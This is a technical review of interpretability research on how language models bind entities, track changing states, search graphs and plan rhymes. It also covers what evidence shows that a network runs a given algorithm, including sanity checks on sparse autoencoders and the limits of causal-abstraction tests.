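The examples in a prompt may mostly supply the rule, because the weights already contain the machinery for following it. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel traced the three stages in three model families as the number of examples increased, and found that the stages already worked before the models could do the task well. When the prompt had no examples, patching in activations from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. When it had one example, patching raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. Function vectors raised accuracy without examples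 to as much as 86%, but only if the retrieval stage was intact.

### Who loves what

To retrieve the token that has the role of A, the model must represent which token that is. The same problem arises in the story "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie." If the activations contained only the two people and the two foods, they would not show who loves which food. Connecting each person to the right food is called binding.

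Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models add a label to each member of a pair:

| Token | Vector |
|---|---|
| Pete | Pete + first name label |
| jam | jam + first attribute label |
| Ann | Ann + second name label |
| pie | pie + second attribute label |

To output the food Ann loves, the model looks up the label for "Ann", which is the second one, and retrieves the food with the same label. The labels depend on the order of the pairs, not on the people or foods, so the same labels work for any story.

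Feng and Steinhardt's own stories placed two people in two countries and asked which city each lived in. For each of 500 stories, they subtracted the first country's vector from the second's, then averaged the results. Averaging cancels out the particular countries and leaves the difference between the two labels. They could then exchange the labels without changing anything else by adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's.

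In LLaMA 30B, this reversed the answers. The model matched people with the right places at least 99% of the time before the exchange and at most 3% of the time after it. Exchanging the people's labels instead had the same effect, and exchanging both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Swapping the two people's positions in the model's token position information hardly affected the answers, so a label is more abstract than a place in the text.

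The labels carry over between tasks. In stories with three people, accuracy was 88% when the researchers replaced the labels with ones estimated from similar stories, and 71% with labels estimated from descriptions of colored shapes. Guessing would give 33%. Every sufficiently large model they tried in the Pythia and LLaMA families used such labels, but the researchers also found a question-answering task where a model bound the items differently.

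A simple label for "second pair" works less well in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine three signals. For the question "What does Ann love?", these are:

- a positional signal, which points to the second pair
- a lexical signal, which points to whatever food goes with "Ann"
- a reflexive signal, which points directly to "pie"

All three normally lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers patched the vector at the last token of one story into another, just before the model retrieved the answer:

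| Story | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the patch | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Supplies the patch | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

In the first story, the positional signal now leads to "jam", the lexical signal to "ale" and the reflexive signal to "pie". If the patch had no effect, the answer would still be "tea".

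The researchers ran such tests on nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. With 20 groups in the list, the positional signal determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end. In the middle, it was spread over several neighbouring groups and accounted for only about 20% of answers. The other two signals became more important there. The reflexive signal matters most for questions like "Who loves pie?". "Ann" comes before "pie", so the vector at "Ann" can't contain information about pie for a lexical signal to match.

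To check whether the reflexive signal is just the answer itself, the researchers repeated the test with a patch from a story whose answer was "cod", a word missing from the story that received it. The model did not output "cod", but it did when they patched one layer later, after retrieval. The earlier vector therefore contains something the model can use only if the word it points to is in the text.

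For Gemma-2-2B, a formula that adds the three signals gave answer probabilities very similar to the model's own, averaging 0.95 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Using position alone gave 0.44, slightly worse than treating every item as equally likely. When the researchers put 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the groups, the lexical signal weakened and almost no positional information was left for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

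In these stories, the facts stay the same once the model has read them. In a longer story, Ann might give Pete the pie, and the model would have to update the binding.

### When symbols change meaning in every problem

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested what a small network learns when it cannot give each symbol a fixed place on a circle. Todd was also first author of the work on function vectors.

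The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of about 200 facts such as "mt=w". Each fact gives the result of combining two elements of a group, which is a set with an operation that follows certain rules. Examples of such operations are adding hours on a clock and combining rotations and reflections of a polygon. The groups had up to ten elements, and the symbols came from a vocabulary of 16. The researchers assigned symbols to elements at random for each sequence, so "m" could stand for 1 in one sequence and for a reflection in the next.

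The model learned to answer questions almost perfectly even when neither the fact nor its reverse had appeared in the sequence. It did nearly as well on groups of eight elements that it had not seen in training. To find out how the model did this, the researchers wrote sequences that each made one strategy possible. The examples below use a clock with four hours, where s, m, t and w stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The accuracies are for sequences of 50 facts.

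| Strategy | Facts in the sequence | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the same fact | mw=s | mw=s | 100% |
| Copy the reversed fact | wm=s | mw=s | 98% |
| Recognize the element that changes nothing | st=t | sw=w | 99% |
| Rule out answers already used | ms=m, mm=t, mt=w | mw=s | 97% |
| Chain facts together | mm=t, mt=w, tt=s | mw=s | 60.2% |

The fourth strategy works because combining m with different elements always gives different results. If m, t and w are already the results of combining m with other elements, only s is left. The fifth uses the rule that m combined with (m combined with t) equals (m combined with m) combined with t.

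Interventions supported the first four. A single head did nearly all the copying. Over 97% of the time, it promoted whatever token it attended to, whether or not that token was correct. It also copied reversed facts, which is a mistake in groups where the order matters. For questions involving the element that changes nothing, one head promoted both symbols in the question, and the copying head lowered the score of the symbol that earlier facts had identified as that element. For ruling out answers, the researchers found 16 directions that represent which symbols belong to the same group. Copying the values along these directions from another sequence gave the predicted answer in 99.8% of tests.

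These strategies depend only on whether symbols are the same, where they appear and which ones appear together, and they involve no circles. On sequences where copying was impossible, the third and fourth strategies could solve about 68% of questions and chaining could solve another 17%, while the model got 87% right. Since the model was unreliable at chaining, some of its success probably comes from a strategy that nobody has identified.

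A rule can thus work for any symbol and still cover only some problems. In that respect the model resembles the collection of arithmetic shortcuts that Nikankin and colleagues described, except that its rules do not depend on particular numbers. The model's accuracy collapsed on magmas, which are sets with an operation that need not obey laws such as associativity. No strategy could have done well there, because the facts in the sequence do not determine the missing ones.

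Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied the training data more systematically. They trained small models on the ABA and ABB patterns and estimated the average difference between the two roles at the third token. Then they swapped the roles in new prompts and counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer. The model almost never switched when trained on 200 different examples, and always switched when trained on 100,000. The rate was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens and close to 100% with 500 or more.

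The most telling comparison was between models that all did well on prompts like those in training. When any token could be A or B, 98% of answers switched. Almost none switched when each token had always been A or always been B in training, because a model could learn which tokens were A instead of comparing them. A model trained this way with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed when the researchers reversed the tokens' roles, but models with larger vocabularies still succeeded.

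Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two stages that Yang and colleagues found. Instead, they applied the rule by gradually rotating the vector at the last token. Li and Webb also trained a network with no attention, and its answers switched 100% of the time too. So a network can have an interchangeable variable for A without any of the heads in the three-stage account. Nobody has yet worked out how this network computes it.

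## Tracking a changing state, searching and planning ahead

Suppose Ann gives Pete the pie, Pete trades it to Joe, and Joe puts it on a shelf. To say where the pie is, a reader has to apply each event to the result of the one before. A transformer has a fixed number of layers to do this before it writes its next token, which limits how many dependent steps it can take unless it learns to do several at once.

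### Shuffled objects

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied a very simple version of this problem. A model reads a list of shuffles and has to give the order of the objects after each one. They used GPT-2 and Pythia models, some already trained on general text and some not, and trained them on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. Here is a short example with three:

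| Move | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | ABC |
| 1. Swap the first two | BAC |
| 2. Move the first to the end | ACB |
| 3. Swap the last two | ABC |
| 4. Swap the first two | BAC |

The obvious procedure is to apply the moves one at a time. If each move takes a layer, Pythia-160M, the main model in the study, could apply at most about a dozen moves, because it has 12 layers.

Some of the models instead seem to combine neighbouring moves before working out the order of the objects. Moves 1 and 2 together have the same effect as swapping the last two objects, and moves 3 and 4 together bring the last object to the front. Applying these two combined moves to ABC gives ACB and then BAC. The next layer can combine pairs into groups of four, and so on up a tree:

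activations at move t after layer l ≈ combined effect of the last 2^l moves

Seven layers are enough for 100 moves this way, because 2⁷ is 128.

Other models first work out the parity of the order, which is whether producing it takes an odd or even number of swaps. Moving the first object to the end takes two swaps, so the four moves take 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 5. An odd number of swaps can only turn ABC into BAC, ACB or CBA, which rules out half of the six possible orders. To choose among these three, the model uses a tree-like procedure to work out one more piece of information, such as which object comes first. The form of this extra information varied between training runs.

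With three objects, a model could avoid the tree. If S swaps the first two objects and R moves the first to the end, then swapping the last two is the same as S followed by R, so the four moves become S, R, S, R, S. An R counts as −1 if an odd number of S's come before it and +1 otherwise. Here the two R's cancel out, and three S's have the same effect as one, which gives BAC. This only requires counting, which a fixed number of layers can in theory do for sequences of any length. Li and colleagues found no evidence that models use this method or apply the moves one at a time.

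To tell the tree and parity procedures apart, researchers changed the first move of a sequence, then patched in the original activations at one layer for every token up to some position. In a model that uses a tree, patching a short stretch of tokens restores the original answer in early layers. Later layers need a much longer stretch because information about the first move has travelled further along the sequence. Both kinds of model behaved this way when changing the move left the final parity the same. When the change reversed the parity, models that start by computing parity gave answers with the wrong parity if the patch came after about layers 3 to 5, because the last token already held the parity of the changed sequence by then.

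Several other tests agreed with this one:

| Test | Tree only | Parity first |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for parity | fails until the last layer, or throughout | succeeds from early layers |
| Strongest preference of any head for odd moves (three objects) | 3.3% | 90.1% |
| Sequences longer than in training | parity and order fail at the same length | parity stays correct for longer |
| Order of learning | parity and order together | parity, then order |

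The percentages are the share of sequence lengths at which a head gave clearly more attention to odd moves than to even ones.

These tests rule out some procedures, but Li and colleagues point out that passing them does not prove that a model uses exactly the procedure described. Accuracy also fell steeply on sequences only a little longer than those in training, though the models that used only a tree generally did better on longer sequences.

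Model size had little effect on which procedure a model learned. Pythia models usually learned the tree if they had already been trained on general text and the parity procedure if they had not, while GPT-2 models were split about evenly. Models first trained to predict parity were more likely to learn the parity procedure. All of these models were trained specifically on shuffles, so the experiments don't show whether models track objects in ordinary stories the same way.

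### States that never appear in the text

Sometimes a model has to infer the state as well as update it. In a hidden Markov process, a hidden state changes at random from step to step, and each state tends to produce certain symbols. An observer sees only the symbols. The best way to predict the next one is to keep a belief, meaning a probability for each state, and update it after every symbol:

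new belief in a state ∝ chance that the state produces this symbol × chance of being in that state now, given the old belief

Suppose a process has two states and stays in the same one 90% of the time. The first state produces X 80% of the time and Y otherwise, and the second does the reverse. If both are equally likely at the start, one X raises the belief in the first state to 0.8. Before the next symbol, the belief falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 because the state may have changed. A second X raises it to 0.92, while a Y lowers it to 0.42. This one number contains everything in the history that helps predict later symbols. A simpler method uses only the last few symbols and gives each a weight.

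In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 general-text models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on sequences from 75 such processes. The models had to learn each process from the sequence itself. Their predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the sequence got longer, but no single standard algorithm matched their behavior across all processes and lengths.

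Dai and colleagues then patched activations in Qwen-3-1.7B. They compared processes in which the last symbol is nearly enough to identify the state with noisier ones in which the longer history matters. For the noisy processes, a probe could easily read a prediction made from the last symbol alone, but patching that prediction had almost no effect. Patching a prediction made by weighing the last four symbols had a much stronger effect. They conclude that the models approximate the best method using a limited window of recent symbols.

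The experiment is better evidence against the one-symbol method than for the window method. For the window method, the researchers patched its scores for the next symbol. Changing a model's representation of its prediction should change its output, however the model arrived at that prediction. Patching the optimal belief also steered Qwen.

There is stronger evidence that a one-layer transformer trained on a single three-state process predicts from a window of recent symbols. It attended mostly to recent symbols, and its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor that uses the last eight symbols.

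In another pretrained model, OLMo-2-1B, a probe could read the optimal belief from the activations, but patching that belief had no effect. Even replacing the whole activation vector with one from another sequence did not produce the prediction that the new belief implied. In the last layer, this replacement necessarily gives the model's own prediction for the other sequence. So OLMo's predictions probably didn't follow the belief even without patching, although its activations contained it.

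### Counting identical items

*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) studies a task with an even simpler state. A model sees a row of identical items and has to say how many there are. Each item adds one to the total, which is not written anywhere. This count is itself the answer, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its character counts to break lines.

A counting test covered 205 models, some with and without written reasoning. Wherever a limit could be located, accuracy stayed near 100% up to some length and then collapsed. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. The limit also depended on the symbols. One leading model could count the letter "a" up to 89 with commas in between, but only up to 19 with section signs. A counter that worked the same way for any symbol would have the same limit in both cases.

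In six open models, a linear probe could read the number of items from the last token of the prompt at every depth tested. Changing that value at the last token did not change the answer. Shifting the count at all the item positions, from the middle layers onward, did change the answer in three models. This suggests that these three models collect the count across the items and later move it to the last token. When there were more items than a model could count correctly, the probe's reading still rose with the true count in early layers but fell in the last layer, so some information about the count was present in the model but did not reach the answer.

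The most direct test replaced the activations at the last 8 to 12 items with those from a donor sequence of a different length, then let the original sequence continue. If those activations hold a running total, the model should continue from the donor's count. gpt-oss-20b gave exactly the answer expected from the donor's count in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma-4-26b in 9 of 20, and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18.

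Dai and Fan tried the same edit in Gemma-4-26b on short histories of objects changing places. They replaced the activations at the last swap with those from a different history, the donor. This moved the reported locations towards the donor's in 28 to 59% of questions, compared with 13 to 39% for a sham edit. The model still correctly reported the swap that differed between the histories in all 48 cases in every condition, so the edit could change the reported locations without changing the model's account of the text. But the ranges overlap, and with so few objects, a wrong answer can match the donor's by chance. This is modest evidence from one model that the activations near the end of a history hold the current state.

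### Searching a graph

Finding a route is harder than following a list of moves, because the model has to choose between branches. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The model read the links in random order, then a goal and the root, and had to write the path from the root to the goal. It found the correct path in 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

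Suppose the links include 1 → 4, 1 → 2, 4 → 7 and 7 → 9, and the model has to get from 1 to 9. Looking forward from 1, it cannot tell whether to go to 4 or 2. But each node has only one parent, so the model can work backward from the goal:

| Layer | What the attention head does |
|---|---|
| 1 | stores each link's starting node at its end node, and copies the goal, 9, to the last token |
| 2 | finds the link that ends in 9 and copies 7 |
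| 3 | finds the link that ends in 7 and copies 4 |
| 4 | finds the link that ends in 4 and copies 1 |

The path has now reached the root through 4, so 4 is the next node to write. The heads after the first layer work much like induction heads, except that they copy the token before the match instead of the one after it. Because these steps start in the second layer, a six-layer model can take at most five of them.

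To test this, the researchers replaced a head's output with the output the same head produced on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head supplies only that node, the replacement should not hurt performance. The model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five links.

For longer paths, the model also works backward from other nodes. It stores these pieces of path at tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, and later joins them to the piece that starts at the goal. Patching those tokens had little or no effect on paths of up to five links but a large effect on longer ones. As a heuristic, the last two layers also raise the scores of the current node's children unless they are dead ends. The model therefore uses a general procedure when it has enough layers to trace the whole path, and relies partly on the heuristic when the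 path is longer. The detailed analysis covers only trees whose links appear in order from the bottom up.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) studied more general graphs, in which a node can have several parents. Its small transformers seem to search from every node at once. Each node's vector holds the set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer can merge sets. If node 1 can reach 3, and 3 can reach 5, merging their sets adds 5 to node 1's set. A set can double in size at each layer, much like the groups of shuffles. The researchers reconstructed this procedure from the attention operations that mattered on individual inputs. They found it for most test graphs in trained models but not in an untrained one.

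Whether a model learned to search depended on its training data. When trained on ordinary random graphs, in which most goals are only a step or two away, it did badly at longer searches. It became nearly perfect when the training data had equal numbers of searches of every length. But a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could manage 13 and 14 steps and nothing longer, perhaps because its training didn't require it to merge the largest sets available.

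*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) showed an even clearer effect of training data. A one-layer transformer can determine whether two nodes are connected if they are at most three links apart. It learned the algorithm when no distance in the training graphs exceeded three links, but came to rely on a heuristic when some distances were four. Limiting the distances to two also made the algorithm hard to learn. To learn it, the model needed examples at its three-link limit and few or none beyond it.

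The transformer in *Spectral Journey* (2025) finds shortest paths by comparing distances between learned vectors, rather than following links one after another.

### Chained facts and planned rhymes

These small networks were each trained on a single task. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model trained on general text, links facts to answer a question. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The attribution graph has a path from "Dallas" to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut that skips the Texas features.

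Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for saying a capital, as the graph predicted. When the researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping "spider" for "ant" in a later Claude model gave the same kind of evidence. Swapping in a place that was not a US state sometimes took a stronger intervention, so the step may be partly specialized for US states.

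A model can also use an intermediate result without writing it out. For "(4 + 5) * 3", features for the sum make the answer "9" more likely, but they also feed into features that produce "27" when the model has detected that a multiplication follows.

When a model plans, a later word affects the words before it. Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second line of a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the line.

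Several interventions support the view that these features are a plan:

- Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break made the model write a line that led to "habit".
- Replacing both words with "green", taken from another poem, changed the ending, but only when the researchers did it at the line break.
- Activating "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems made the model end its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. It often restructured the line so that the word would fit.

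The "rabbit" features also helped promote the word "like" in the middle of the line. A general tendency to write about rabbits could explain the changed endings, but not why the timing mattered so much.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the dictionary may lack features for some of the words. The experiments show planning only one line ahead, and they do not show that the model compares several complete lines before choosing one.

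### Why depth limits the number of steps

A layer can use only results from lower layers, whether from the same token or, through attention, from earlier ones. If each step takes one layer and needs the result of the step before, a model with 12 layers can take at most 12 steps before it outputs a token. A longer text gives the model more places to store results and work in parallel, but no more layers.

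Combining steps in a tree lets a model work on later steps before it has the result of the earlier ones. For shuffles this takes fairly little room, because the combined effect of any number of moves is another shuffle. Three objects can be shuffled in 6 ways and five in 120. In a process with thousands of states, a combined step might have to record where each state would lead, which could take far more room than the single state that a step-by-step procedure keeps.

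Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, calculated how much a tree-like approach can help with search. They proved that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look ahead

1 + 2^(k−3) steps

Working backward one link per layer, without the extra pieces of path, gives only k − 1 steps:

| Layers | One link per layer | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
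| 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 12 | 11 | 513 |

The formula describes weights that Ma and Sojoudi constructed, and training may not produce them. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, eight-layer models became less likely to learn the task as the graphs grew, and making the models larger did not reliably help. These models were tiny by current standards and were trained only on graphs, so the result is weak evidence of how well today's largest models search.

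Even doubling does not remove the depth limit. The counting trick tracks three objects in a fixed number of layers, but it does not extend to five. As Li and colleagues explain, if a standard conjecture about circuits holds, tracking five objects needs a depth that grows with the logarithm of the number of moves. Many other problems, such as evaluating a long logical expression, can be rewritten as shuffles of five objects, so the same limit applies to any method that solves all of them.

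### Writing the steps down

A model can take more steps by writing out its reasoning. Each token it writes becomes input to the first layer, so the next pass through the layers can start from a result that took all of them to compute.

Depth-first search moves to an unvisited neighbour whenever there is one and otherwise goes back a step. A model that writes down every node it visits needs fewer layers to do this, because it works out only one move at a time and can find the visited nodes by attending to its own text. Ma and Sojoudi proved that two layers are enough on a graph of any size, provided the vectors grow with the number of nodes. The first layer joins the two ends of each link, and the second looks up where the current node leads. With a single layer, the heads, width and numerical precision would together have to grow with the square of the number of nodes. Ma and Sojoudi also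 proved that training can find the two-layer solution if the examples are suitably designed. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) examines how written steps can similarly replace layers when finding paths in trees, where the model writes the path from the goal up to the root before writing it from the root to the goal.

Search can still be hard to learn when a model writes out its steps. The three-layer models in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* could learn depth-first search on all the graph sizes tested, but they had more difficulty with larger graphs, and adding parameters did not make learning easier.

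Models trained on general text must choose which operation to carry out at each point in their reasoning. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) looked for reusable operations, which they call algorithmic primitives, mainly in Microsoft's Phi-4. One of their tasks was the traveling salesperson problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They grouped the model's activations into 50 clusters and used the surrounding text to label each cluster's role, such as computing a distance or going to the nearest unvisited city. They then turned clusters into vectors by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads, as in the earlier work on function vectors.

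Adding the nearest-city vector increased the proportion of routes that follow the nearest-city rule by 56%. A vector for generating routes increased the number of different valid routes by 144%, but the proportion that follow the nearest-city rule by only 5%. These are the largest effects across several layers and strengths. The vectors were not always this specific, since the nearest-city vector also doubled the number of words about checking. But each behavior responded most to a vector related to it.

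Some vectors also worked across tasks. The researchers used a simple exercise to extract a vector for naming the first node of a path. When they added it just after Phi-4 had proposed a route, the model mentioned the route's first city more often. A vector for the last node did the same for the last city.

Lippl and colleagues tested whether primitives combine by using one task in which the model finds the end of a path and another in which it picks the node with the higher reward. Adding the vectors for the two tasks made Llama-3-8B choose the end node with the highest reward almost as well without examples as it normally does with them. The same method failed in some of the Phi and Qwen models, so a model can have reusable operations without being able to combine them by simple addition. These experiments show that a vector can trigger an operation, but not how the model carries it out.

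Written steps help only if the model can record the state in a form it can use later. Dai and Fan compared 13 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised the number of object swaps they could track by a median factor of 4.6, but the number of identical items they could count by a factor of only 1.07. A note such as "the cup is now on the left after the third swap" refers to a particular event in the text, but "40 so far" is harder to use if every item looks the same, because the model cannot easily find the fortieth again. In Gemma-4-26b, written reasoning also undid the edit to the object histories in 38 of 39 cases, because the model could reread the swaps and work out the locations again.

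## What counts as proof that a model runs an algorithm

The experiments with shuffled objects ruled out some procedures without proving that any model used the one that remained. Most claims about algorithms in language models are in a similar position. The field has no settled standard for judging them, though Barez and colleagues propose a common framework. Roughly from weakest to strongest, the evidence for such a claim can be that:

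1. the model's outputs fit the algorithm
2. probes can read the algorithm's intermediate quantities from the activations
3. changing those quantities changes the output as the algorithm predicts
4. the account still holds on inputs unlike those studied
5. researchers can rebuild or edit the parts and get the result they expect

### A claim about brackets

Suppose a small transformer reads a string of brackets and, after each one, must classify the string so far as complete (no bracket is still open) or incomplete. A researcher claims that the model keeps a count, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one, and outputs "complete" when the count is zero. After "(()(", for example, the count would be 2.

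In fact the model does something slightly different. An attention head gives equal weight to every bracket so far and averages the same +1s and −1s:

average = count / number of brackets

The model answers "complete" if the average is below 0.05. This always works on its training strings, which had at most 20 brackets. The smallest positive average such a string can have is 1/19, or about 0.053, because the count can be 1 only when the number of brackets is odd.

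| Test | If the model counts | If it averages |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of up to 20 brackets | always right | always right |
| Probe for the count, strings of 20 brackets | succeeds | succeeds |
| Patch from a string with four open brackets into a complete one, both with 20 brackets | answer becomes "incomplete" | answer becomes "incomplete" |
| 21 brackets, one still open | "incomplete" | "complete" |
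| 21 brackets, three still open | "incomplete" | "incomplete" |

The probe succeeds on the averaging model because all its strings have the same length, so the count is exactly 20 times the average. Patching can't distinguish the count from the average for the same reason. But patching does show that the model uses something that rises and falls with the count, which the probe alone could not show.

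Longer strings reveal the difference. A single failure at 21 brackets would be ambiguous, because the model might never have learned to handle the 21st position. But that would probably cause mistakes however many brackets were open, whereas averaging predicts a mistake only when exactly one is open. The researcher can also edit the model to lower the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.01, which should move the first mistakes from 21 brackets to 101. That result would be strong evidence that the model averages, although it wouldn't test the other parts of the algorithm, such as how the model recognizes a bracket.

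### Readable features in random networks

Researchers often take a feature with a clear label as a sign that the model has learned to represent something. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether such features require any learning in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of similar size. A language model described a sample of features from each, then used the descriptions to predict which tokens activate the features. In the largest model, these predictions were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained original. The gap was wider in the smallest models.

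The scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave a token a new random vector each time it occurred. What matters, then, is that the same token always starts from the same vector. Random weights can preserve this kind of structure. If an activation vector x is a sum of a few features, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = strength₁ × (W direction₁) + strength₂ × (W direction₂) + …

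The strengths are unchanged and only the directions are different, so an autoencoder can find the features again. The autoencoder can have an easily described feature for one rare word even if the network has learned nothing about that word.

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained model, features covered a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while in the random copies most still activated on only one or a few. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that features from trained models are meaningless. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found a sharper contrast by measuring how much a slight change in each feature going into an MLP changes each feature coming out. In trained models, far more of these effects were close to zero than in random ones. This measures what the network does with its features,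 so it is closer to the evidence needed to show that a model runs an algorithm.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made the autoencoder partly random instead. In one version, the directions that its entries write stayed at their random starting values. In another, the directions that its entries read did. A third version let the written directions move, but only while their cosine with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. The partly random autoencoders came close to the fully trained ones:

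| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 still allows a learned component of length 0.6. That is nearly 30 times the typical overlap between random directions in Gemma-2-2B, the study's main model. The third version's good scores are therefore less surprising than those of the versions with fixed random parts.

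Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. This test is harsh because 20 active features in 100 dimensions typically interfere with a reading by about 0.45, nearly three times as much as 100 would in Llama 3 8B. It was not impossible, though, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. Under that same condition, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features and still explained about 67% of the variance.

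### Mappings that do the work themselves

Interventions avoid some of these problems. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory behind many of them, partly to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories about models. On this view, an algorithm describes a network if its intermediate quantities can be mapped to parts of the network so that changing a quantity has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part. A quantity rarely has its own neurons, so researchers usually train the mapping. They use it to convert the activations into new coordinates, copy some of these from one input to another, and convert the result back. The score is the share of these swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

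Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is uninformative if the mapping can be any reversible function. The proof's assumptions include that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for every possible answer, each layer has some activations that lead to it. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the inputs from their activations, computes what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and writes activations that produce that answer. The network can therefore pass the test even if the algorithm is only in the mapping.

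This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a task that Schiffman also studied, naming the person who is given something. The proposed algorithm first works out which of the two people mentioned is the giver. With a flexible mapping, swaps in untrained Pythia models gave the predicted answer 100% of the time. The researchers could also align the algorithm, though less perfectly, with trained models too small to do the task.

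Simpler mappings were more informative. A linear mapping, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, scored almost perfectly in the 410-million-parameter model only at the end of training, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Flexible mappings also failed on test sentences with names that weren't in the mapping's training sentences. An intervention is therefore much better evidence if the mapping is linear, works on new content and fails on an untrained copy of the network.

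Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may supply part of the answer. A model could also store a quantity in a form that no linear mapping can isolate. Sutter and colleagues see no general way to choose between the risk of missing a real quantity and the risk of inventing one, and they recommend deciding case by case.

### Many explanations for one small network

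In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to build this from simpler operations, including:

- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

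The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that could each do the task perfectly on their own, and an average of about 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical operations. They then took two candidate procedures and looked for groups of neurons that responded to swaps exactly as each procedure predicted. They found 159 such matches, including some for each procedure.

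The problem grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. The problem shrank when the network had to learn several logical operations at once, up to about four. A language model has far more neurons but also uses them for far more tasks, so it is hard to extrapolate from these results.

The numbers are large partly because "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, and many different procedures agree on all four. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only in connections that don't affect the output. But the problem also occurs in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

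One reply is that an explanation does not have to be unique to be useful. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. If two accounts of a model predict the same behavior and support the same edits, an engineer may have no reason to choose between them.

If uniqueness matters, Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest circuit is enough, because an account with one more neuron could still be the right one. They suggest requiring researchers to justify what an explanation leaves out as well as what it includes. One demanding way to do this is adversarial ablation, which searches for the most damaging way to remove everything outside a circuit. Researchers can also look for inputs on which the rival accounts make different predictions. For the clock and pizza procedures,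 these include numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

### Longer inputs

The most common test on unfamiliar inputs is to give a model inputs longer than those it was trained on. Models often fail this test, including those trained to track shuffled objects and those trained to search graphs.

Such a failure can support a proposed algorithm if the algorithm predicts it. The small transformer that finds paths through trees should run out of layers on long paths, so the change in its patching results on those paths supports the proposed algorithm. A failure is stronger evidence against an algorithm that should have handled the case easily.

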